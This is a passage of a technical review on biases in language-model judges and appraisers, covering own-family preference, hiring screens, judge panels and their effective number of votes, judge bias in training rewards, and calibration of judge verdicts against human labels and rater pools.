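For formal biases, the method could already help a running system. Xu and colleagues used the judge's activations to predict when a cue would lower its score, and tested the predictions on three benchmarks kept out of training. Given one case in which the score dropped and one in which it didn't, the method ranked them correctly 82% of the time, compared with about 63% for a method that used only the text. A controller could receive this warning with the score and get a second opinion before acting. Gubernaut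 couldn't do this with its present appraiser, Claude, because Anthropic doesn't give customers access to the model's activations.

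## Appraisers from different model families

A controller that has reason to doubt a score can have another model score the same answer. Developers who do this often choose a model from a different family, and some replace the single appraiser with a panel drawn from several families. The best-documented benefit is protection against own-family preference, a judge's tendency to favor answers from its own family. Using different families protects much less against value bias, because models from different families make many of the same errors and seem to share some values.

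### Measuring own-family preference

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open models judge one another: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Each family answered 194 prompts, giving six pairs of answers per prompt. A judge from every family compared every pair in both orders, making 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own answers, so any favouritism had to be towards another model in its family. If a judge's choice changed with the order of the answers, the researchers counted the pair as a tie.

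Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others can confuse favouritism with differences in answer quality. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62% of the available support and the other families' answers 46% on average, but this 16-point gap may exist because Qwen's answers were better.

To separate the two explanations, write P(k, a) for the average support that the judge from family k gives to answers by family a. Each comparison divides one point between two answers, so every judge's average is 0.5, and

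P(k, a) = 0.5 + q_a + g_ka

Here q_a is how far above or below average the panel rates family a, and g_ka is the amount judge k adds for that family. By definition, the q terms sum to zero over the four families, and the g terms sum to zero for each judge and for each family of answers. Family F's own-family preference is g_FF.

Suppose we compare the judge's support for F with its average support for the other three families. Their q terms sum to −q_F, so they average −q_F/3, and in the same way their g terms average −g_FF/3. The difference is

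(q_F + g_FF) + (q_F + g_FF)/3 = 4/3 × (q_F + g_FF)

so quality is still mixed in with the bias. Now suppose we keep the answers fixed and compare judges, subtracting the average support that the other three judges give to F. The term q_F is the same for all four judges and cancels, which leaves

g_FF + g_FF/3 = 4/3 × g_FF

Awuni and colleagues call this difference the lift. Their results show how much the correction matters:

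| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other three judges | Lift, in points | Uncorrected gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | about 6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | about 6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

The Qwen and Yi judges favoured their own families equally. The uncorrected gap makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi perfectly fair because the panel rated Qwen's answers highest and Yi's lowest. The average lift was 6.7 points.

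The lift could still reflect quality that only the related judge noticed. To check this, three annotators compared 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. The researchers excluded one annotator, who agreed poorly with the other two, and the remaining two gave the same verdict on 266 pairs. Adding these verdicts to the statistical model left the effect of sharing a family almost unchanged (0.370 before and 0.382 after, in log-odds). Quality as judged by these two annotators therefore doesn't explain the preference, although they agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.48).

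A more promising explanation is that judges prefer familiar text. Awuni and colleagues recorded the probability each judge assigned to each token of the answers. A typical token had a probability of about 50% in an answer from the judge's own family and about 25% in an answer from another family. Controlling for these probabilities reduced the effect of sharing a family by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. This doesn't show that familiarity causes 61% of the preference, since an answer may be predictable to a judge because it meets the judge's standards for a good answer. To test whether familiarity is the cause, an experiment would have to change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

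The judges were also very sensitive to position, reversing 55.4% of their choices when the answers switched places. Gemma reversed 78.8%. Random inconsistency can't explain a rate above 50%, because a judge that picks one answer with probability p reverses itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. The reversed pairs count as ties, which dilutes the lift. The lift was 21 points on pairs with a stable verdict, but this isn't a better estimate because Qwen contributes far more of those pairs than Gemma does.

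Even a lift of 6.7 points could decide a close contest. It is larger than eight of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking, although the two scales aren't quite the same. All four families date from 2024 and none is closed, so the size of the effect in current commercial judges is unknown.

### Job applications that models write and screen

Hiring is a practical case because applicants increasingly write with the same models that employers use for screening. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 CVs that people had written before such models were common. A model wrote an opening summary for each CV, then chose between its summary and the person's. The researchers calculated the probability of choosing the model's summary minus the probability of choosing the person's, after adjusting for features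 of the writing such as length and tone. For the five larger models, the difference was 67 to 82 percentage points, which means they would choose their own summary about 84 to 91% of the time.

In a simulation of 24 occupations, candidates were 23 to 60% more likely to reach the interview stage when the screening model wrote their summary than when they wrote it themselves. The disadvantage for human-written summaries was largest in fields such as sales and accounting.

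These figures may reflect a preference for model-written text in general rather than for the judge's own, because no judge compared a person's summary with one by a different model. When both summaries came from models, most of the preference disappeared. DeepSeek-V3 still favoured its own summaries, by 15.5% over Llama 3.3's and 12% over GPT-4o's, but Llama showed little preference and GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's. With people's verdicts as the measure of quality, none of these preferences was statistically significant. Dussert cites the study as evidence that judges favour their own family, but it tested only whether they favour their own text, not whether they favour text by other models in the same family.

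In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the eleven then scored the applications from 1 to 10. When the judges saw the CV together with the letter, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored its own letters 0.22 points above the average score it gave the same candidates. The difference was 0.19 points for GPT-5-mini and 0.14 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

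Each of these numbers compares different writers under one judge, so it has the flaw that Awuni and colleagues corrected. Across all the judges, letters by DeepSeek, GPT-5-mini and Gemini scored 0.10, 0.12 and 0.12 above average, respectively. Subtracting those figures leaves 0.12 for DeepSeek, 0.07 for GPT-5-mini and only 0.02 for Gemini. Nearly all of Gemini's apparent favouritism is therefore explained by the other judges also rating its letters highly.

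The ranking that the judges share can keep good candidates from getting an interview. All nine judges tended to give lower scores to letters from the two small models that applicants can run for free on their own computers. In the worst case, the 25 stronger candidates for a job used one of these, Llama 3.1 8B, and the 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. About 1.8 of the stronger candidates then fell out of the top half, in addition to roughly two who would have fallen out anyway because of noise in the scores. Pagan and colleagues attribute the ranking mostly to style, such as how closely a letter matches the job advertisement. Switching to another of the nine judges would probably help these applicants very little.

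Xu and colleagues also tested a panel as a remedy, having each large judge vote with two very small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B. The preference for the large judge's own summaries over human-written ones fell by 60 to 71%. For GPT-4o, it fell from 82% to 30%.

Much of this reduction may come from diluting the large judge's vote. Suppose the two small models voted by flipping coins, and the large judge chose its own summary with probability p. The majority would choose that summary with probability 0.25 + 0.5p, which cuts the bias in half. Coin flips would have brought GPT-4o's bias down to 41%, and would also have discarded much of whatever good judgment GPT-4o has. The largest relative reduction was for Llama 3.3, whose two partners were also Llama models, so mixing families can't be what reduced the bias.

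### Favouring an author and favouring a value

Own-family preference depends on who wrote the text, while a value bias depends on the judge's values. When an appraiser rates how hostile a user's message is, usually no model wrote the message, so own-family preference doesn't arise, but a value bias can still fully affect the score. Gubernaut's planned swap to an appraiser from another family would therefore test how Claude rates hostility, not whether it favours text from its own model family.

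The two can overlap. A judge that values caution will tend to favour models that write cautiously, and models from its own family may well write that way because they had similar training. The formula above would count this as own-family preference, since it raises g_FF. But if judges from every family value caution equally, the whole panel gives cautious answers a higher q, and the correction removes that advantage as though it were quality. The estimator is well designed for its purpose, but it can't detect a value bias that all the judges share.

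Changing families can also replace one value bias with another. A developer who uses a Llama judge instead of a Qwen judge to assess Qwen's answers removes Qwen's 7.6-point advantage, but the Llama judge may have its own biases, such as the relative preference for agency that Christian and colleagues found in reward models built on Llama.

### Nine judges and two votes

A panel is meant to avoid dependence on any one judge's leanings. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed using several smaller models from separate families instead of one large judge such as GPT-4. Across six datasets, their panel performed better than a single large judge, was less biased towards its members' own answers, and cost less than a seventh as much.

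How much a panel helps depends on whether its members make mistakes on different cases. Suppose there are n judges whose errors have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of φ. The variance of their average error is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

[nσ² + n(n − 1)φσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)φ]

With m fully independent judges, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

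m = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli applied this formula to nine judges from seven families. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so

m = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 ≈ 2.18

More judges of the same kind would add little. At this correlation, five judges are equivalent to 1.95 independent votes and a hundred are equivalent to 2.52. The limit is 1/φ, or about 2.56, however many judges are added.

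The judges did a textual inference task, in which they read two sentences and decided whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and an answer that differed from their majority counted as an error. The task did not test moral judgment, and the correlation could be higher or lower on questions of value.

On this task the panel chose the majority's label 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, 71.8%. The best judge scored higher than the panel on two other inference datasets (84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%) and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers (95.5% to 92.7%). Rewording the prompt hardly changed the number of effective votes, but having the judges reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

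Mixing families lowered the average correlation between two judges only slightly, from about 0.44 within a family to 0.39 across families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different families, had the highest correlation of any pair, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel was worth 1.93 votes, fewer than before, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

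Ambiguous items account for some of the correlation, since any rater may disagree with a narrow majority. But people seem to be less alike than models. Kohli estimates that ten of the original annotators are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset.

This result is compatible with that of Verga and colleagues, because a panel can beat a typical judge and still lose to the best one. Verga and colleagues compared a panel with one large judge in common use, while Kohli compared a panel with whichever member turned out to be best. On Kohli's main dataset, the nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average and the panel was right 72.0% of the time, so the panel was clearly better than a judge picked at random. Finding the best judge requires correct labels, which a developer may not have.

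A panel can outperform every one of its members even when it has few effective votes. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels in online shops. These judges amounted to only about 2.6 effective votes, but together they outperformed each individual judge. Family mattered more here, as errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. For this task, adding a judge from a new family helped more than adding another prompt for a model already on the panel.

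Newer models still share mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared three language models from 2026 with Jev, a typed decision model. In the cases where Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. So the judges didn't err independently, even though they came from different developers and Jev produces a different kind of output.

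### Values that the families share

The number of effective votes doesn't measure shared bias directly. A correlation shows whether judges' errors rise and fall together from case to case, and a bias that is the same in every case doesn't rise or fall. If the judges share a constant offset c, the panel's average squared error is

c² + σ²/m

A larger or more varied panel reduces only the second term. Even if nine judges had completely independent errors, and so counted as nine votes, c would stay the same.

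Rao and Callison-Burch found offsets of this kind. They had judges rate essays, dialogues and other texts on seven sets of graded criteria. On six of the seven, Jev and all three language models gave lower ratings on average than people did. The gap may come from unwritten conventions the people followed in using the scale, rather than from a difference in values. Either way, a developer who compared only the models would have seen broad agreement and missed that they were all harsher than people. PoliticsBench's judges, chosen from across the political spectrum, also shared an offset on a deliberately balanced answer.

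*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) provides more direct evidence by comparing models with people on short moral scenarios. Most models favored care and fairness over authority, loyalty and sanctity more than people did. Models from different developers also differed from one another, so using an appraiser from another family could reveal part of this lean. But within each developer's line, the larger and more capable models were further from people, so a stronger appraiser could make the problem worse.

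Shared leanings can also depend on small details of wording. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) tested nine models from six families on sentences that differed only in gender and pronouns, and the models classified each sentence as fair or unfair. The most accurate model was 19.6% more likely to classify a sentence as fair if it was about one non-binary person in the third person, and 22.9% more likely to classify it as unfair if it was addressed to several men. Some biases of this kind appeared in all six families, so a vote among those families would not remove them.

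Agreement among models does not always indicate bias, however. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the value-based decisions of ten models on 3,000 everyday dilemmas and found correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair, while 47 people varied far more. Yet the models ranked the values in much the same order as people did on average, and differed mainly in scoring all the values higher. An appraiser like this might have sensible priorities but still poorly represent anyone whose priorities differ from the average.

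Models can also reach the same verdicts as people for different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority of human annotators on 88 to 89% of ethical cases, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. The verdicts alone show little sign of a shared bias. But the models gave moral grounds in different proportions than the annotators did, which could lead to different verdicts on other kinds of cases.

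### Panels as a training signal

A panel can also supply the rewards for training, where any bias its judges share would pass into the trained model. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) began by testing how much the choice of a single judge matters. They trained copies of a small Qwen model on medical questions, each with one of five judges using the same rubrics. Before training, the model scored 0.257 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers. Afterwards, the scores ranged from 0.296 with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as the judge to 0.339 with GPT-4o mini.

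The judge also affected what the model became good at. Training with DeepSeek V3.1 as the judge led to better results on emergency referrals and communication, while GPT-4o mini led to better results on expressing uncertainty. Unlike the experiments with planted biases, this one swapped ordinary judges, but it measured the quality of medical advice, not the trained model's values.

Averaging Gemini's and DeepSeek's scores didn't help. The resulting model scored 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 achieved with each judge alone. Liu and colleagues then discarded the answers on which the judges disagreed strongly. They trained with GRPO and gave each disputed answer the average reward of the undisputed answers in its group, so its advantage was zero and the model learned nothing from it. Discarding about 5% of answers raised the score to 0.347.

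The best result, 0.364, came from using DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini together and also giving more weight to the more certain rating. On science questions, the same approach scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, but the difference was not significant over five training runs.

The medical gains may be partly luck. Their margins of error cover the choice of test questions but not differences between training runs. The benefit was also sensitive to the threshold, which the researchers chose using part of the same benchmark. On that part, the score was 0.314 with nothing discarded and 0.330 at the chosen threshold, but 0.301 at a slightly lower threshold and 0.273 at a slightly higher one.

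Discarding disputed answers has a drawback that an average score can hide. Liu and colleagues warn that it could remove cases where one judge correctly flags a safety problem that the other misses. It could also remove cases where the judges' values differ. Suppose one judge scores a frank answer about assisted dying 5 out of 5 and the other scores it 2. The answer is left out of training, so it doesn't push the model toward or away from similar answers, and the model's original tendencies on the subject are more likely to remain. The undisputed answers still carry any bias that both judges share.

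Dussert proposes asking a person when judges disagree. This keeps information that discarding disagreements would lose, and it suits legal and moral criteria, where a dispute may mean that the rule itself is unclear. Dussert built the proposal into the design of a compliance system but left the evaluation for later work.

### What a swap or a panel can detect

Replacing one appraiser with another reveals only the difference between them. In the notation used earlier, a score contains a shared bias c, a family bias f and a bias j specific to the model. If two appraisers score the same case, then apart from noise the difference is

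(c + f₁ + j₁) − (c + f₂ + j₂) = (f₁ + j₁) − (f₂ + j₂)

Comparing scores after swapping one appraiser for another cancels out any bias they share. A large difference shows that at least one appraiser is biased, but not which one. No difference could mean that neither is biased or that both have the same bias. A swap can therefore show how much a system depends on its choice of appraiser, provided the developer also repeats each appraiser's scoring to measure noise. When the system judges text written by models, a swap also directly tests whether judges prefer text from their own family, as long as the answers stay the same and only the judge changes.

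A panel can also help identify likely errors in individual cases, because its judges often disagree when the majority is wrong. In Kohli's main dataset, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of them. They disagreed on the other 681, and the majority was wrong on 36.9% of those. Reviewing every disputed item would have caught about 90% of the panel's errors, but it would have required people to review 68% of the dataset.

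The remaining errors are those on which all the judges agree. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) studied these in a panel of small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models that checked factual claims. When the researchers had altered a number in a claim, all three models accepted it about 3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent, and about 18 times as often when the altered detail was a name. No rule based on disagreement can catch these errors, but they disappeared when the judges could consult a trusted reference text.

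No comparable reference text can settle how hostile a blunt message is or how frank an answer should be. To find a value bias that all the judges share, people have to review some of the unanimous verdicts as well as the disputed ones. A small sample may miss it. If the bias affects one unanimous verdict in a hundred, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no affected verdicts.

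## Calibration against human judgments

*Calibration* means measuring the gap between a judge model's verdicts and those of a reference group of people on a sample of cases, then correcting for it. It can reveal a bias that all the available models share. The correction is simple to calculate, but measuring the gap takes a fair number of human labels, and the result depends on who provides them.

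### Correcting an average

Suppose a model judges 10,000 posts and approves 70% of them. People then judge a random sample of 200. On those 200 posts, the model approves 68% and the people approve 60%, so by their standard the model is 8 points too lenient. Subtracting 8 points from 70% gives a corrected figure of 62%. If a is the model's verdict on a post (1 for approval, 0 for rejection) and h is the human verdict, then

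corrected rate = (average of a over all posts) + (average of h − a over the sample)

Machine learning researchers call this prediction-powered inference (PPI). *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that survey statisticians have used the same formula since the 1970s. Because the sample is random, the corrected rate is right on average no matter how poor the model is.

The corrected figure can still be off in any one sample, because the 8-point correction comes from only 200 posts. The correction's standard error is about s/√200, where s is the standard deviation of h − a. Suppose the model approved 26 posts that people rejected and rejected 10 that people approved. Then s is about 0.42 and the 95% margin of error is 5.8 points either way, so the true figure could easily be 57% or 67%. Halving the margin would take 800 human labels.

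The 200 human labels alone would have given 60%, with a margin of error of 6.8 points. Matching the corrected figure's precision without the model would have taken about 276 human labels, so the model's 10,000 verdicts added only as much precision as about 76 more human labels.

Adjusting the weight given to the model's verdicts makes the estimate slightly more precise. The corrected rate can also be written as the human figure of 60% plus 2 points, because the model approved 2 points fewer posts in the sample than overall. If the model predicts human verdicts only moderately well, it makes sense to add only part of those 2 points. Multiplying them by the best weight, 0.65 in this example, gives an estimate of 61.3%, which is as precise as one from 326 human labels. In general, this method reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the model's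 verdicts and people's. Here ρ is 0.62, so the method needs 39% fewer labels.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The reductions in their experiments were smaller. Their theorem concerns tasks with correct answers, but the formula above suggests that savings will also be small on questions of value, where models and people often agree less. If a model and a person approve equally often, ρ equals Cohen's kappa, so a kappa of 0.5 saves only a quarter of the labels.

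### Biases that cancel

A single overall correction can miss large biases in opposite directions. Suppose half the posts are about politics and half about religion, and people approve 60% of each. The model approves 70% of the political posts and 50% of the religious ones. Its overall rate is 60%, the same as the human rate, so the correction is close to zero and leaves the 20-point gap between topics almost unchanged.

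More human labels don't make a comparison between groups more accurate if they all go into a single overall correction. Mozer derives this for a trial in which a model scores essays from two groups of students. The correction shifts both groups' scores by the same amount, so the error in the comparison equals the difference between the model's biases on the two groups, whatever the size of the sample.

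The remedy is a separate correction for each topic, but each correction then relies on fewer labels. With 100 labels per topic instead of 200 overall, the margin in the earlier example grows from 5.8 to about 8 points. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) recommends collecting more human ratings for the types of case where the model predicts them poorly. If s were 0.5 for posts about religion and 0.2 for an equal number of posts about recipes, standard sampling theory would assign 143 of 200 labels to religion and 57 to recipes.

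A developer can also correct for two error rates instead of one average difference. In the first example, the model approved 92% of the posts that people approved and 33% of those they rejected, so it erred mainly by approving posts it should have rejected. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these rates into the estimate and lets them differ between types of output. But the developer still has to choose the types, and a bias on a topic that nobody separated out will stay hidden.

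Some developers skip the human sample and remove a bias they already suspect, such as a preference for long answers. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes a set of machine-written summaries where removing this preference made the judge worse at finding the best ones, because people also gave longer summaries higher scores. The same could happen with a judge that favours cautious advice. A developer can't know how much people share that preference without asking them.

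### Correcting single scores

The corrected rate of 62% is an estimate of how many posts people would approve, but it doesn't identify which ones. A controller acts on individual scores, so it needs a rule that turns each model score into the score people would probably give. The simplest rule is a straight line:

predicted human score = α × model score + β

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) proposes fitting such a line separately for each metric. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored 242 customer service conversations with a voice agent, about half in retail and half in telecoms. Three people scored the same conversations under the same definitions, but most of the comparisons use only one person's scores. In retail, the judges' scores across ten metrics correlated with the human scores at 0.91 for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for GPT-5. In telecoms, the correlations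 were only 0.30 and 0.59. Singh and colleagues conclude that a linear correction is reasonable for retail but may not be enough for telecoms.

They didn't fit the correction or test it on new conversations, and the retail correlations are weaker support for it than they look. Each one compares the judge's averages with people's across different metrics. A correction for one metric requires the judge's scores to rise and fall with people's from one conversation to the next, which the study didn't measure. One metric, the number of turns the agent needs to recover from an error, also has much larger values than the others, and leaving it out lowers the correlations to about 0.70 and 0.76.

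The largest gaps were on safety in telecoms. According to the main annotator, the agent obtained the customer's confirmation before 99% of irreversible actions, such as changing a plan. The judges put the figure at 19 to 20%. Singh and colleagues define a higher score as a safer agent, so the judges were much stricter than the humans, although the paper describes the humans as stricter about safety.

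They trace the gap to calls that the agent passed to human staff. If a customer's SIM card is locked, passing the call on is the safe choice, but the scoring guide was ambiguous about this. The judges sometimes credited the agent for its caution and sometimes penalised it for leaving the task unfinished. Adding 80 points to every score would correct the average but not the scores for individual conversations, because you can't tell from a score alone which interpretation the judge used. The guide therefore needs a clearer rule before anyone rescales the scores.

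Human scores can also vary too much between annotators to serve as a target. In one set of telecoms conversations, the three annotators' average counts of recovery turns were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9, so a line fitted to one annotator's counts would match another's badly.

Poor record-keeping can also make a judge's scores misleading. In *Four Ledgers, Not One Score*, Chang and Zhu (2026) examined a system for checking notes about care patients. Software had planted errors in the notes for testing. Reviewers confirmed 22 of the planted errors, rejected 9 and added 79 of their own. From these counts, a standard scoring program would have calculated that the judge was right about 71% of the errors it reported and found 22% of all errors. But nobody had saved any output from a judge for those cases, so the figures described only the planted errors.

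### Correcting the training signal

The same correction can be applied inside training, where an uncorrected bias would pass into another model. DPO, the training method that skips the reward model, minimises a loss, a number that is high when the model favours the answer that the label rejects. Xia and colleagues calculate this loss on many AI-labelled pairs of answers, then subtract an estimate of the error caused by the AI labels:

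corrected loss = (average loss with AI labels) − (average of w × [loss with AI label − loss with human label])

The second average covers only the pairs with both kinds of label. The weight w adjusts for the possibility that those pairs contain different sorts of answers from the rest.

They tested this with three judges, adding a known bias to each. One favoured the first of two film reviews when they were close in sentiment, one favoured longer summaries, and one favoured dialogue answers to which its own model assigned a high probability. The judges agreed with the target labels only 63 to 67% of the time. In the main tests, 20% of the pairs had target labels. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat a fixed set of comparison answers.

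| Judge's added bias | DPO on mixed labels | Corrected DPO | DPO on target labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order (film reviews) | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Length (summaries) | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Its own style (dialogue) | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed 29 to 55% of the gap between mixed labels and target labels. It helped less when target labels were scarce. With 5% of the summaries labelled, the gain was 2.4 points as scored by the model that had supplied the target labels and 0.4 points as scored by an outside judge, GPT-6 Luna.

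The target labels in these tests came from models rather than people. A sentiment model labelled the film reviews and Claude Haiku 5.5 labelled the rest. The standard is therefore known exactly, which makes this a clean test of the method, but it only shows that a small set of labels can pull training towards the labeller's judgments. The added biases also concerned order, length and style. The researchers trained one model per setting, so the margins of error leave out variation between training runs.

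A value bias on a rare subject would be harder to correct. If 1% of conversations are about assisted dying, a random sample of 1,000 human labels will contain about ten on that subject, far too few for a reliable estimate of the judge's error there.

### Whose judgments?

All of these methods take the human labels as correct, so labels from two groups of people can give different corrected figures, both correctly calculated. The model approved 68% of the 200 sampled posts. If a second group approved 75% of them, the model would be 7 points too strict by that group's standard, and the corrected figure for all 10,000 posts would be 77% instead of 62%.

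Real reference pools can differ by even more. *Jury Duty* (Lee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared six multimodal judges, which take in images as well as text, with five raters from the United States and five from mainland China on 626 generated images of food, fashion and architecture. Each image came with a question that had no factual answer. For example, Americans tend to associate convenience-store food with low quality, while people in China often see it as fresh and reliable. Raters agreed well within each pool, but the correlation between the pools was −0.12, and their average ratings of an image differed by 1.77 points on a 1-to-5 scale. Both pools recognised which culture an image came from, so they were disagreeing about its merits.

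The judges' average distance from each pool depended on the image:

| | Distance from US raters | Distance from Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
| American images | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese images | 1.83 | 0.94 |

One cause is that the judges seldom gave a 1 or a 2, so their ratings were closer to those of whichever pool was more generous. Lee and colleagues deliberately chose many images that would split the pools, so the overall lean towards the Chinese raters partly reflects that choice. A different set of images might reverse the lean.

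They then tried to move the judges towards one pool or the other. Giving a judge an American or Chinese persona shifted its ratings in the expected direction by roughly half a point. But on Chinese images, five of the six judges stayed closer to the Chinese raters even with an American persona. Writing the prompt in Chinese instead of English made little difference. The country of the judge's developer made a difference of only about 0.1 points, and on Chinese images both the American and Chinese models leaned towards the Chinese raters. Replacing an American judge with a Chinese one would therefore change much less than replacing the reference pool.

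Showing the judges examples of human ratings failed to calibrate them. Each judge saw five rated images, one for each point on the scale. On Chinese images, the judges did not use low ratings more often than before, gave more 5s, and moved further from the US raters. The results were similar whichever pool had rated the examples.

Lee and colleagues didn't try a statistical correction, but their averages suggest that a linear one would work poorly. The US raters scored American images 2.20 points higher than Chinese ones, the Chinese raters scored them 0.85 points lower, and the judges scored them 0.16 points higher. A linear correction would have to magnify the judges' difference about fourteenfold, along with any noise, to match the US raters, and reverse it to match the Chinese raters.

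Ten raters are too few to represent two countries, and all ten knew both cultures well, which probably made the pools more alike. A smaller test with 30 pairs of real photographs found a weaker version of the same pattern. The study's main recommendation, to report a judge's agreement with each pool separately, holds regardless of the size of the effect. If one pool rates an image 1 and the other rates it 5, a judge that gives it the average, 3, agrees with neither pool.

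### Raters who change

A reference pool's standard may also drift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that raters who spend long periods on distressing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. If raters share an employer, schedule and material, they may drift together, so hiring more of them under the same conditions wouldn't remove the shift.

Similar errors also make a sample less informative than its size suggests. The effect can be calculated with the same formula that showed nine judges were equivalent to about two independent votes. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, are about as informative as 48 independent raters. The formula also applies when one person provides several labels. If ten people had each labelled 20 of the 200 posts, with the same correlation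 within each person's labels, the margin of error would be nearly 10 points instead of 5.8.

The drift is a hypothesis. The evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderators, and nobody has measured how it affects the people who compare answers for training. A developer could test for drift at little expense by mixing the same few cases into raters' work at different times. Stable differences between raters are better supported. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk review one study that found raters' beliefs and identities affect which remarks they label as toxic, and another that found language datasets and models align most closely with younger, white, Western and college-educated people.

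### Keeping the spread of answers

Calibration usually reduces each case to one human answer, such as a majority vote or an average. Suppose five people rate the hostility of two messages from 1 to 5. All five give the first message a 3. Two give the second a 1, one gives it a 3 and two give it a 5. Both messages average 3, but a service might well want to handle them differently.

If the appraiser predicted the whole spread of human judgments, the controller could use a rule such as "act if at least 30% of people would find this hostile". Jury learning, one of the methods that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe, keeps the views of dissenting raters instead of merging all ratings into a majority label. The operator then has to decide how much weight to give a minority's reaction, which averaging would set by default.

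*Modeling Subjectivity in Cognitive Appraisal with Language Models* (2025) compared models with people who had rated everyday events on psychological scales. The models came fairly close to the average human rating but were poor at predicting how much those ratings varied. A smaller model trained on human ratings predicted the average best but was no better at predicting the variation. Common methods for calibrating a model's confidence often failed too.

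Giving the model a different personality and background for each rating reduced the average distance between predicted and actual ratings on 1,200 events from 1.08 to 0.96 points for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. It barely changed the distance for a Llama model of similar size. All the large models in this test date from 2024. Each event had only five raters, so the spread of human ratings was a rough estimate.

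When a verdict affects only one person, that person can be the reference pool. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) adapted a model's advice to individuals using a questionnaire that measures 19 values. For each advice question, they gave the model the two relevant values that mattered most to the user. The resulting advice matched users' priorities better than advice based on their age, gender, politics and ethnicity, or on all 19 values at once. A similar profile might help an appraiser judge how a particular user would take a blunt remark. It can't settle whether a public post should stay up, because that verdict affects everyone who might see the post.

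### Does calibration only change whose values count?

One objection to calibration is that it just replaces the model's values with the raters'. If a moderation service corrects its judge to match the ratings of ten company employees, users are subject to those employees' idea of hostility. The method of combining the employees' answers adds further value judgments. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (Reani, Zhang and Tian, 2026) cites research by Baum and Slavkovik which found that different ways of combining conflicting moral views move the value commitments without removing them. For instance, a majority vote gives the targets of an insult no more say than bystanders.

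Calibrating against human judgments makes the choice of values explicit, which is an advantage even if the raters are no wiser than the model. A model's lean is a by-product of training that perhaps nobody intended or noticed, whereas a developer picks the reference pool of raters and can describe it. Users, regulators or the raters themselves can then object to the pool, and the developer can replace it without building a new model.

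It does require disclosure. A company that advertises a "human-validated" judge without saying who the humans were makes its values harder to challenge, because the label suggests that the matter is settled. The reply also depends on calibration having replaced the model's values. In *Jury Duty*, personas and examples left much of the judges' lean in place, and a single overall correction can leave opposite biases on two topics uncorrected. The system then applies a mixture of the raters' values and the model's, but its documentation mentions only the raters.

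Developers can check whether the choice of pool matters by correcting the same verdicts towards more than one pool. In the example above, the approval rate was 62% by one group's standard and 77% by the other's. If the developers would set the same threshold at either rate, they don't need to resolve the disagreement. Otherwise, someone responsible for the service has to decide whose standard to apply and defend that decision, because collecting more labels from either group won't settle it.
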